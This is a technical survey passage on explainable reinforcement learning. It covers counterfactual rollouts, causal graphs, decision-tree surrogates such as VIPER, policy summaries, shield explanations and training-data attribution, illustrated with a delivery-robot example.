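To find out what another action would have led to, an analyst can force that action from a saved simulator state and average the returns of many rollouts. The result depends on how the actions after the forced one are chosen. If the agent's own policy chooses them, the average return estimates Q(s, a) for that policy, but a good policy may undo the forced action immediately. Suppose the robot could turn back after one safe step on the short route. If it were forced to take that step on a wet floor, it would step back and go the long way, for a return of 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. Short would seem only 2 points worse than Long instead of 9, and the rollouts would never include the fall that the robot is avoiding. Reward difference explanations have the same limitation. A person who asks "Why not the short route?" means the whole route, so the analyst should force every action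 along it.

Chance affects how many rollouts are necessary. On a wet floor with a full battery, a single video of each route would usually make the robot's choice look wrong, because Short beats Long whenever the robot doesn't fall. For the gap between the averages to be twice its standard error, the analyst needs about

n = (2σ / gap)²

rollouts of Short, where σ is the standard deviation of its returns. With σ = 14.7 and a gap of 9, that is 11 rollouts. On a dry floor, falls are rarer and σ is only 6.5, but the gap is just 1.5, so it takes 76.

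Someone investigating an accident may want to know what would have happened on that particular trip if the agent had acted differently, which an average over many trips doesn't show. Finding out requires replaying the same chance events with a different action. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018) uses this idea to train an agent on predicted alternative outcomes of real past experience, instead of on episodes that a model generates from scratch. A real robot has no random seed to restore, so the analyst would have to infer the conditions of the trip, such as how slippery the floor was that day.

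Some methods report an action's probability of success instead of its return. Saulières describes one by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, with later versions that learn the probabilities during training or approximate them. Percentages are easier to understand than returns, but they can misrepresent the reason for an action. For example, on a dry floor with a full battery, Long succeeds every time and Short succeeds 95% of the time, but the robot takes Short because it saves three steps.

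### A user study of alternative outcomes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that forces the agent's second-best action and then follows the agent's policy for seven steps. The resulting video shows the real car and the alternative one together as they move apart on a simulated highway.

The researchers trained three agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right. Participants saw four scenes for each agent, then judged which of two rewards it prioritized. In one study, each person saw a single kind of explanation, while in the other, each saw all three kinds, one per agent.

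| Explanation | Share correct, 115 people with one kind each | Share correct, 49 people with all three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | Not included |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

In both studies, combining the bars with the video was significantly better than either explanation alone. This makes sense, since the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the video shows what it does. Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for the single explanations as better than random, which is hard to reconcile with questions about two rewards, where guessing would be right half the time.

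People's preferences didn't match their performance. In the study where they saw all three explanations, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. The group that saw only scenes got the fewest answers right but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

Amitai and colleagues had also tried showing the states with the largest differences in action value. In those states, the agent returned to its original path so quickly that the two videos were almost identical. For future work, the researchers suggest forcing the agent to take a sequence of actions.

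### Explanations from a causal graph

Rollouts show what happens after an action, but a viewer has to work out why. A causal graph is meant to show the steps between the action and its outcome. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts from a structural causal model, in which an equation gives the value of each variable from its direct causes. Its action influence model has separate equations for separate actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes this as amounting to one causal model per action. For the robot, the equation for falling under Short would contain the floor, and the equation for stranding under Long would contain the battery.

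A person draws the graph, including the direction of each arrow. During training, the system fits the equations to the agent's experience by regression. To answer a "why" question, it follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the first and last links of the chain. To answer a "why not" question, it works out the conditions under which the other action would be best and reports only how they differ from the actual conditions. In one example from the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The system explains that the agent had one depot and would need three before barracks became the better choice, and that its goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

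In one study, 120 participants watched the agent play, with or without explanations, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8. Participants given causal explanations averaged 10.9, significantly higher than the 9.0 with explanations that named only a relevant variable and the 8.5 with no explanation. Those given a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than no explanation. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, and Madumal and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

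An action influence model describes how actions affect the environment, but the agent may choose them for other reasons. Like a critic fitted after training, the model could show that the unlucky robot's detour on dry floors is a mistake, but not why the robot makes that mistake.

### Who supplies the graph

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing a ready-made graph is a weakness of their method. They expect people to find the arrows easy to specify and note that the arrows can be tested against data, but such tests can't expose every mistake. Suppose someone draws an arrow from the lamp to falling and leaves out the floor. The lamp is on exactly when the floor is wet, so the regression fits perfectly, with a 40% chance of falling on Short when the lamp is on. The resulting explanation would wrongly imply that switching off the lamp makes the short route safe.

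Data can reveal the error caused by leaving out the battery, but only barely. If the equations were fitted to trips with randomly chosen routes, they would give Long an average return of 3.5 at every battery level. They would then predict Long on every wet floor, which is wrong on only 2% of trips.

Later methods learn the arrows from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* uses statistical tests of whether two variables are still related once others are known. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) replaces these tests with a faster procedure. For each pair of variables, a model made of many small regression trees predicts how one changes, given the other and all the remaining variables. The method then estimates the effect of raising the supposed cause, and draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates all have the same sign.

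Experts still choose the variables, and the method assumes that they have included every relevant one. If they include the lamp but omit the floor, the method will draw the same false arrow as before.

To test fidelity, Zhang and colleagues predicted agents' actions from the learned graphs and compared the results with those of an ordinary decision tree.

| Environment | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
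|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (a small strategy game) | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The graph did better in three of the four environments, but the accuracy figures cover only situations in which the graph contained at least one cause of the action.

The user study involved eight people with long experience of strategy games. They answered eight of eight prediction questions correctly with the causal graphs, and four of eight with Shapley-based feature scores and access to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the questions may have favoured the graphs. One question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a graph of influences between unit types shows this almost directly.

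Comparing the graph with the rules of the game is a stricter check. Bases produce workers, and barracks produce heavy units, so the graph should contain both links. When the researchers raised the threshold from 90% to their standard 95%, the graph lost the arrows from the agent's base to its workers and from the enemy's barracks to its heavy units. A missing arrow therefore doesn't mean there is no influence. The data may have varied too little to show it, for instance if almost every recorded state contained exactly one base.

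With a simulator, an analyst can test a causal arrow by changing the supposed cause in a saved state and continuing the game from there. Zhang and colleagues tested one prediction this way, that building more heavy units would reduce the number of enemy heavy units. A new heavy unit then destroyed an enemy one. Enemy units also die in ordinary play, so confirming the arrow would take repeated runs with and without the change.

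## Describing the whole policy

Explanations of single decisions don't describe the agent as a whole, because few people read enough of them to come across the rare cases. The two main ways to describe a whole policy are a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the agent, and a policy summary, which is a small selection of states or episodes that shows the agent at work. A surrogate gives people an explicit rule, but that rule may be wrong about the agent. Viewers of a summary see only the agent's real behaviour, but they have to infer the rule themselves and may get it wrong.

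### Training a surrogate on the states it reaches

The simplest way to build a surrogate is to record the agent's observations and actions and fit a decision tree to them. Once the tree chooses the actions itself, however, a mistake can take it into states that the agent never visited, where it makes more mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly a student's mistakes can compound. If the student errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and each step costs at most 1, its extra cost over T steps can grow as T²ε. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and ε is 1%. A test on the teacher's records would predict one mistake per episode, but a student that gets every step wrong after its first mistake would make about 37 on average.

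Their solution is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which collects training data in the states that the student reaches:

1. The teacher acts, and the student learns from the teacher's states and actions.
2. The student acts. For every state it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken there.
3. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection.
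4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the algorithm keeps the student that does best in validation.

DAgger is well suited to explaining agents because the teacher is a trained network, which can label thousands of states in seconds, a task that would be slow for a person. The student must be able to act in an environment or simulator, and logs of the agent's own behaviour can't replace one.

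With DAgger, the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the student itself visits. Here u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the simple method's.

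The delivery robot makes one choice per trip, and that choice doesn't affect the next trip, so its surrogates can't drift. They could drift if the battery charge carried over from trip to trip.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts all wrong actions equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, present VIPER, which gives each state a weight based on the teacher's action values:

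w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the largest loss in expected return that one wrong action could cause in that state. VIPER collects data as DAgger does, but before fitting each tree it draws a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights. As a result, states where mistakes could do more harm have more influence on the tree, even with a standard tree-fitting program. For teachers that have action probabilities but no action values, VIPER uses log π(a | s) in place of Q.

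When the robot's battery is full, the weight is 1.5 on a dry floor and 9 on a wet floor. When the battery is low, the weight is 16.5 on a dry floor and 6 on a wet floor. The table compares four surrogates. Its last column shows how often each one agrees with the robot after VIPER weights the trips.

| Surrogate | Trips matched | Average return in control | Return lost | Weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
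| Always Short | 82% | 4.40 | 1.62 | 61% |
| Long if the battery is full | 28% | 4.94 | 1.08 | 74% |
| Long if the floor is wet | 98% | 5.90 | 0.12 | 97% |
| Long if the floor is wet and the battery is full | 100% | 6.02 | 0 | 100% |

"Always Short" matches the robot far more often than the battery rule does, but it earns a lower return. It is wrong on 18% of trips and loses 9 each time, while the battery rule is wrong on 72% of trips but loses only 1.5 each time. Ranking the four surrogates by weighted agreement gives the same order as ranking them by return.

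Bastani and colleagues prove that a student that agrees with its teacher more often can earn far less reward. In an environment they constructed, one student earns no reward, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the teacher shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Another student disagrees on a substantial share of steps and earns almost as much as the teacher.

VIPER weights each state by the loss in expected return from choosing the worst action there. This is exactly the loss from a mistake when there are only two actions, but it can overstate the loss when there are more. For example, a state with two equally good actions and one disastrous one gets a high weight, even if the tree's only mistakes are between the two good ones.

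Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong (with a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels), a simplified Pong with one paddle, and the pole-balancing task cart-pole. In all three, trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes earned a perfect score, as the original networks did. These trees were about a tenth the size of the ones DAgger produced. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

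"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" converts networks into decision trees mainly to prove things about the trees, which is much easier than proving them about networks. When the researchers tried to prove that the tree for simplified Pong never misses the ball, the check found a case in which it did miss, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. Such a proof covers only the tree, so if the network stays in control, it could still miss the ball in any state where the two disagree.

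### Choosing between agreement, return and size

Return is the right measure for a surrogate that will replace the agent, but an explanation also needs high agreement with the agent. The battery rule has a higher return than "Always Short" but misdescribes 72% of the robot's trips. It exactly describes a different agent, the robot retrained without a view of the floor or the lamp. A designer should therefore report both return and agreement, preferably for each condition separately.

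VIPER's weights can also make a tree omit a habit that barely reduces reward. The robot loses very little reward by always fetching its two boxes one at a time, so a small tree that concentrates on more serious mistakes might leave out this habit, even though it is what the analyst wants to understand.

Larger trees can copy an agent more closely, but people find them harder to read. The delivery robot needs only two splits for perfect agreement. A tree with 999 nodes has 500 leaves, and its longest path has at least nine tests. A person can follow one path to see how the tree reaches one action, but can't keep all 500 paths in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, arguing that its deep trees are explainable because a computer can list the rules behind an action, but that people can't do the computation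 themselves.

A tree's size depends partly on the fitting method. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Size also depends on the kind of split the tree uses. Suppose a car brakes when the distance ahead is less than twice its speed. A tree that tests one reading at a time needs many splits to approximate this rule. Oblique trees can compare several readings in one split, which makes them shallower, but each split is harder to read. If no tree of a reasonable size fits the agent well, the extracted policy will perform poorly, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out.

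Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the surrogate and the agent rely on the same information. If a designer replaced "the floor is wet" with "the lamp is on" in the last surrogate, it would still match the robot on every trip, and a tree-fitting program would have no basis for choosing between the two versions. DAgger wouldn't help, because the lamp is on exactly when the floor is wet in every state the student reaches. Telling the two versions apart would again require a test with the bulb unscrewed.

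The same problem arises when the surrogate uses different inputs from the agent. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that their Pong agent had memorised the moves leading up to its winning shot. A tree based on the positions of the ball and paddles would probably make those moves look like a reaction to the ball.

### Dividing the state space into regions

A policy may be simple in most situations and complicated in a few. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) therefore divide the state space into regions and give each its own linear function, a weighted sum of the readings that sets the action. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest.

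The method starts with one region and fits its function to the agent's recorded actions. It then looks for states far enough from the centre where the agent's critic gives the function's action a low value. It clusters these states, uses the cluster centres as the centres of new regions, and repeats the process. The researchers compared this with adding centres at random, averaging over 20 runs.

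| Task | Return of the agent | Critic-guided: return (functions) | Random: return (functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (reaching a goal around a pit) | 15.2 | 13.5 (3.6) | 13.4 (6.4) |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 (5.8) | 91.9 (14.4) |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 (55.9) | 160.8 (152.0) |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 (116.7) | 195.1 (363.8) |

Using the critic mainly makes the surrogate smaller, with about a third to a half as many functions as random placement. Random placement earned slightly higher returns on MountainCar and LunarLander. The paper's text also reports a higher return for random placement on SimpleGoal, but its own figures contradict this. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, even the better surrogate lost more than a quarter of the agent's return. The functions learn only from states that the agent visited, so drift may partly explain the loss, but the experiments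 don't test this.

The method could also make better use of the critic. It searches for actions with low values, whereas VIPER measures how much worse an action could be than the agent's own. For the robot's battery rule, the lowest value is −4, on a wet floor with a low battery. The rule is right there, and the value is low only because every option is bad. The rule's error is on dry floors with a full battery, where its action has a value of 5 and the robot's has 6.5.

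The results are easiest to read on small tasks. In MountainCar, a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, and one run needed only three functions. The one that covers the start is

force = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the position and v the velocity. At x = −0.5, the force pushes a stationary car to the left, away from the goal, and switches to the right once the car is moving right faster than about 0.016. The policy therefore backs up the slope to gain momentum before driving forward. BipedalWalker's 117 functions are another matter, since each has a weight for each of 24 readings, for every motor. Deproost and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between regions may offer little insight, because they depend only on which centre is nearest.

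### Learning logical rules

Some researchers express a surrogate as logical rules about concepts that people choose beforehand. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) translate each recorded state into facts such as "a requested shelf is two cells to the north". A program searches for the shortest set of rules that implies the actions the agent took and excludes those it didn't. For the delivery robot, one rule could be "take Long if the floor is wet and the battery is full".

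In one task, two robots deliver requested shelves in a simulated warehouse on an 11 by 10 grid. One learned rule is to move forward when the robot is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

Rules like this are easy to read, but they cover only a small part of the agent's behaviour. The activation rate is the share of the agent's actions that the rules also imply. In the warehouse, it rose from around 8% to almost 30% during training. The rules for loading a shelf did best, and they also worked well in larger warehouses. Movements were harder to capture, perhaps because a robot can make the same turn in several ways.

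Even 30% may overstate how well the rules describe the policy, because the activation rate doesn't count the times when the rules imply an action the agent didn't take. For example, the delivery robot's battery is full every time it takes Long, so "Long if the battery is full" has an activation rate of 100% for Long, even though the rule is wrong on 72% of trips.

Comparing sets of rules can show differences between agents that their scores don't. In a game where two defenders keep an attacker away from a landmark, the defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the attacker's. Veronese and colleagues think this is because each defender learned to cover a different place. The rules also kept changing after the agents' returns had levelled off.

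### Policy graphs

Trees and rules describe the agent's next action but not where it leads. A policy graph shows both. The analyst groups similar states into nodes, runs the agent many times, draws arrows between the nodes, and labels each arrow with an action and the share of times the agent followed it. For the delivery robot, one path would read "dry floor → Short → delivered (95%) or fallen (5%)" and another "wet floor, low battery → Short → delivered (60%) or fallen (40%)".

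How much the graph hides depends on how the analyst groups the states. If one node contains every state in which the robot takes Short, the graph shows a 5.9% risk of falling. This is the correct average, but it hides the 40% risk on a wet floor with a low battery.

A graph can also contain paths that the agent never takes. For the agent that carries a key to the lock of the same colour, if the node "at the junction" includes states with a blue key and states with a red one, the graph will show arrows to both locks. A reader could then follow a path from the blue key to the red lock. Splitting the node by key colour solves the problem, but every split makes the graph larger. Veronese and colleagues add that descriptions based on clusters of states often come from limited sets of trajectories, with no formal way to check how closely they reflect the agent's decisions.

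### Explaining a safety shield

A shield is a separate program that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a set limit and lets the agent choose among the rest. A designer can explain its restrictions exactly, without a surrogate for the network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains the shield with three levels of trees. The first sorts states into safe (all actions are allowed), critical (some are blocked), dangerous (all exceed the limit) and unsafe (a safety violation has already happened). The second shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of state. The third shows how a blocked action could lead to an accident even if the agent acted as safely as possible afterwards.

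Suppose the delivery robot had a shield with a 10% limit on the risk of an accident. A dry floor with a full battery would be safe, as the risk is 5% on the short route and zero on the long one. A wet floor with a full battery and a dry floor with a low battery would both be critical. A wet floor with a low battery would be dangerous, as the risk is 40% on the short route and 50% on the long one, and the shield would allow only the short route because it is less risky. The trees would fully explain the robot's choice on 28% of trips. On the other 72%, the shield would allow both routes, and its trees couldn't show that the robot takes the short one to save three steps.

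Splitting the explanation into levels keeps each tree small. For a simulated three-lane highway where the car can change speed, the shield is a table with 232,216 entries, and a single tree for it has 555 nodes. With levels, the top tree has 57 nodes and the second-level trees average 45. In the simplest highway, a single tree has only 7 nodes, the same as the top-level tree, so the extra levels help very little.

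The top-level tree classifies every state correctly, so it doesn't trade accuracy for size. However, the method needs a model of the environment with known transition probabilities, and it works best when a person supplies useful concepts such as the distance to the nearest hole. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and leave a user study to future work.

### Choosing which moments to show

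A policy summary replaces hours of recordings with a few short clips, so its value depends on which clips the designer chooses. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, looks for moments when the choice of action matters. It scores each state by the difference between the best and worst action values,

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

and shows the highest-scoring states together with the steps around them. If the agent always takes the action with the highest value, this is the same number as VIPER's weight, so the robot's states again score 1.5, 9, 16.5 and 6.

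The highest-scoring state is a dry floor with a low battery. The robot takes the short route, as almost anyone would expect, because the floor is safe and the long route could leave it stranded. A high score means that a mistake would have serious consequences, but it is often obvious how to avoid one.

Viewers can also draw a false conclusion from accurate clips. Suppose a summary shows only the three highest-scoring conditions. The robot takes Short on a dry floor with a low battery, Long on a wet floor with a full battery, and Short on a wet floor with a low battery. All three clips fit the rule "Long if the battery is full", but that rule is wrong on 72% of trips. These trips are on a dry floor with a full battery, the most common condition, which the summary omits because it has the lowest score. Adding a few ordinary trips, chosen by how often they occur, would correct this. A designer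 could also combine the clips with another kind of explanation, or include erroneous examples for contrast.

Without a further rule, the same situation may fill the whole summary. About 8 in 100 of the robot's trips have a dry floor and a low battery, so the five highest-scoring clips would probably all show that situation. A diversity term prevents this by admitting a state only if it differs enough from those already in the summary. The designer has to decide how to measure difference. If the measure compares pixels, a change in the lighting could count for more than a change in the battery light.

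Other selection criteria use how often the agent visits a state, how often it takes each action there, or how predictable the next state is. These identify unusual situations as well as those where a mistake has serious consequences.

### Comparing two agents

Someone choosing between two agents needs to see where they behave differently, and separate importance summaries may not show this. In each of the three conditions above, the robot retrained without a view of the floor or the lamp takes the same route as the original. The clips would look identical, although the two robots choose different routes on 72% of trips.

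An analyst can look for these differences directly with a disagreement summary. The analyst runs one agent and checks at each step what the other would do. When the two actions differ, the analyst lets each agent continue from that state for a few steps, then ranks the disagreements by how much the outcomes differ. For the two robots, every disagreement would occur on a dry floor with a full battery, where the original robot's action is worth 1.5 more.

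The analyst should do this with each agent in turn, because running only the first misses states that only the second reaches. The ranking also needs a common standard, because if each agent's critic valued that agent's own path, a badly trained agent with an optimistic critic could seem to have the better plan.

### Finding the decisive steps

HIGHLIGHTS needs reliable action values, and one terrible option can make an ordinary state look important. Suppose nine of ten actions are equally good and the tenth is worth 20 points less. The state gets an importance score of 20, although an action chosen at random would lose only 2 points on average.

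StateMask, a 2023 method, measures how much an agent's choice matters at each step. It trains a second network to decide, at each step, whether to let the agent act or to substitute a random action. Training encourages this network to randomise as many steps as possible while keeping the final reward close to the original. The steps it learns not to randomise are those where the agent's choice matters most.

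Because the network randomises many steps in the same episode, it can detect when several choices matter together. In a corridor with two chances to turn towards the goal, randomising either turn alone might barely affect the agent's reward, but randomising both could make the agent miss the goal. Scoring one state at a time would understate the importance of both turns. StateMask doesn't need action values, but it does need an environment to train in, and random actions can take the agent to states it would never normally reach. It also identifies when a choice mattered without explaining why, so an analyst might use it to decide which moments to examine with an attribution or a comparison of outcomes.

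### Agents with several objectives

Some agents pursue several objectives at once and let the user set the balance, for example by giving speed and energy saving equal weight. A single importance score can't show which parts of the behaviour serve which objective. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) addresses this by grouping an agent's behaviour into types and estimating what each type contributes.

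One method records 25 episodes for each balance of objectives, cuts them into overlapping segments of 20 steps, and groups similar segments into clusters. It then trains one policy to imitate all the recordings and, for each cluster, another policy to imitate everything except that cluster. If leaving out a cluster raises one objective and lowers the other, that type of behaviour helps to set the balance between them.

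The clearest result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with equal weight on speed and energy saving. Leaving out one cluster raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy score by 15%. Videos of this cluster show short, slow hops. Leaving out a cluster of long, fast strides did the opposite, lowering the speed score by 29% and raising the energy score by 11%. (The paper's discussion reverses the first result, but its figures agree with the videos.)

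In another task, a four-legged robot earns separate rewards for distance along two axes. When the user favoured the second axis, leaving out the cluster in which the robot moved fast in that direction reduced the distance by 61%. Leaving out a cluster in which it stood still made almost no difference.

These effects describe the imitating policies, which don't always behave like the agent. For a swimming robot set to favour energy saving, the agent scored 51 for speed, while the policy trained on all its recordings scored 70. This 36% difference is larger than the biggest effect of leaving out a cluster, which was 28%. The paper gives a single figure for each policy, with no measure of how much it would vary if the training were repeated, so the smaller effects could be due to chance. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the imitators and the agent, and note that the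 amount of training grows with the number of clusters, since each one requires another policy.

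## Tracing behaviour back to training experience

A surrogate or a policy summary can show that the delivery robot takes the long route on a wet floor, but not how training led it to do so. Training-data attribution searches for the training records that led to a behaviour. The main difficulty is deciding what it means for a record to cause a behaviour, because an agent's early experience affects which experience it collects later.

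### What "caused" can mean

Suppose that early in training, with a full battery, the robot took the short route on a wet floor four times. It delivered three times, earning a return of 8 each time, and fell once, for a return of −22. If the robot values a route by averaging its returns, it values Short at (8 + 8 + 8 − 22)/4 = 0.5. It already values Long at 5, so from then on it takes Long.

An analyst could delete the fall from the log and recalculate the averages. Short would then average 8, and the robot would choose it over Long. By this test, the fall caused the robot to take the long route.

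The analyst could instead keep the log in order and skip only the update that followed the fall. This usually gives the same answer, but the order of the trips can matter. A running average moves the estimate all the way to the first return, then halfway to the second, a third of the way to the third and so on. If the fall had been the first trip and the estimate had started at 0, skipping its update would leave the starting 0 in the average, and Short would end at 6 instead of 8.

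The analyst could also rerun training without the fall and let the robot choose its own later trips. Short then looks better, so the robot takes it again on the next wet floor, where the true risk of falling is 40%. Short stays ahead of Long only while falls make up less than 10% of the short trips, since 8 − 30 × 0.1 = 5. There is a 95% chance that a new fall will return the robot to Long within six trips, and with enough trips its return is certain. The rerun produces the same policy, so by this test the fall was not the cause.

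These answers are compatible. The fall explains why the robot switched to the long route when it did, and the slippery floor explains why it would have switched eventually. Someone who wants to know whether the robot would have ended up behaving differently with better luck early on needs the rerun.

Removing one record at a time can also miss a cause. If the robot had fallen twice in five trips, Short would average −4. Deleting either fall would raise the average only to 0.5, still below 5, so testing records one at a time would reveal no cause. Deleting both falls, however, would change the route.

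### The difference between replaying and rerunning

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, states the difference between a replay and a rerun formally. Every update has a weight, normally 1. The analyst changes the weight of one update to 1 + ε, and ε = −1 switches it off while leaving the event itself in the history. Let h be the history up to and including that event, c a possible continuation of training, and F a measure of the final agent, such as its expected return. The expected result is

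Ψ(ε) = Σ Q_ε(c | h) F_ε(h, c)

where the sum is over all continuations. Q_ε(c | h) is the probability that the changed learner meets continuation c, and F_ε(h, c) is the result of training on it with the changed weight. A replay changes F and holds Q fixed, while a rerun changes both. By the product rule, the effect of a small change in the weight is

effect in a rerun = average effect in replays + Σ Q̇(c | h) F(h, c)

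where Q̇ is the rate at which the probability of each continuation changes with the weight. A classifier's photographs don't depend on what it has learned, so Q̇ is zero and the two effects agree.

More replays can't close the gap. Rege proves that two environments can match in how likely every continuation was and in the result of replaying each one, yet respond differently to a changed learner. The exception is when the learner affects later data only through its actions and the analyst knows its action probabilities. The analyst can then reweight each recorded continuation by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to take the actions in it. This works only if the original learner had some chance of doing whatever the changed one would do. The robot fails this condition because it always took the long route on a wet floor after its fall, so there are no later short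 trips to reweight.

The two effects can even have opposite signs. Rege proves this for a two-round bandit (a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between a few actions). The paper's informal explanation is less convincing than the proof, because it involves a reward of zero pushing the learner away from a bad action, and a reward of zero changes nothing under the update rule in the paper's example.

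Replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is small and no action's probability is close to 0 or 1, because its error then shrinks with the square of the learning rate. It is a poor approximation for the robot, since one fall lowers the robot's estimate from 8 to 0.5 and completely reverses its choice. An analyst can also let the data change with the policy for a few rounds and then hold them fixed, in which case the error is the effect that the remaining rounds would have added.

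### Influential records in a fixed data set

Attribution is simplest when the data set is fixed. Off-policy evaluation is one such case: it estimates how well a policy would perform from records of decisions made under another policy. A hospital might use it to assess a treatment policy before trying it on patients. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for the transitions on which such an estimate depends most. The influence of transition j is the change in the estimated value v̂ when the analyst removes it:

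I_j = v̂(without j) − v̂

Recomputing the estimate for every transition would take too long, so they derived formulas that give the exact answer directly. In one version, the estimated value q̂ of an action is an average over N similar recorded cases. Each case contributes r + γq̂′, its reward plus the discounted estimate of what followed. Removing case j changes this average by

(q̂ − (r_j + γq̂′_j)) / (N − 1)

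For the robot's fall, this is (0.5 + 22)/3 = 7.5, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 8. A second term, which passes changes in later values back to earlier states, is zero here because each trip involves only one choice.

The method flags transitions whose influence exceeds a set share of the estimated value (5% in the experiments), and an expert then reviews them. This share is hard to interpret when the estimate is close to zero. With an estimate of 0.5, even one of the robot's successful short trips has an influence equal to 500% of the estimate.

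Gottesman and colleagues tried the method on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. It flagged six of 6,863 transitions. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure dropped sharply but the staff gave no treatment. An intensive-care doctor looked at the readings before and after, and judged that the drop was either a measurement error or too brief to matter. In another, the doctor concluded that a treatment was logged one time step too late. After the researchers corrected the data, the method flagged neither transition.

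Six records are few enough for a person to read, and the doctor found real faults in them. But a record's influence depends on the estimator as well as the data. When the researchers applied three other estimators to the same simulated cancer data, each gave a different list of the five most influential trajectories. The method explains an estimate of a policy's value, not how an agent learned the policy.

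Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed data set, so an analyst can remove records and retrain without changing the remaining data. In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues did this with groups of trajectories. A network converted each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar trajectories. The researchers then trained a new agent for each cluster, using all the data except that cluster. They attributed a decision to a cluster whose removal changed the action, favouring clusters whose removal changed the overall data set least. This required one extra training run per cluster, or eight to ten runs for each of their three environments.

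In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results but could obtain code for only one environment, a small grid world. There, the agent trained on all 60 trajectories valued the starting position at 0.307, and the agents each trained without one cluster valued it at 0.287 to 0.305. The cluster whose removal lowered the value most also received half the attributions.

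The results for Seaquest were less consistent. Removing one cluster lowered the estimated value from 3.57 to 2.01, the largest drop, yet the method attributed no decisions to that cluster. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added two games, and in one of them an agent trained without one of the clusters had a higher estimated value than the agent trained on all the data. They also couldn't confirm that people can recognise the trajectories responsible for a decision, because the original study was too limited.

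A long trajectory may contain several behaviours, only one of which matters for the decision being explained. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide trajectories into segments and attribute actions to the segments. Rajapakse and colleagues also retrain with clusters left out, but their clusters come from recordings of the finished agent, so their results show what a type of behaviour contributes, not which training experience produced it.

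### Gradient similarity within one training round

Most agents collect their own data as they learn, so the data change during training. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, deal with this by explaining one training round at a time, since the data are fixed within each round. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used on-policy algorithm that collects a new buffer of experience in each round.

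Their score compares two directions in which the network's weights could move: the direction in which a record pushes them, and the direction that would increase a chosen target f. For record z_i, the score is

I_i = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z_i)

where θ stands for the weights, L is PPO's training objective, and the sum is over the updates in the round that use the record. A positive score means that the record pushed the policy towards the target. To explain an action, the analyst uses log π(a | s) as the target. To find helpful and harmful records, the analyst uses the average of log π(a | s) × Â(s, a) over the buffer, where Â is the estimated advantage.

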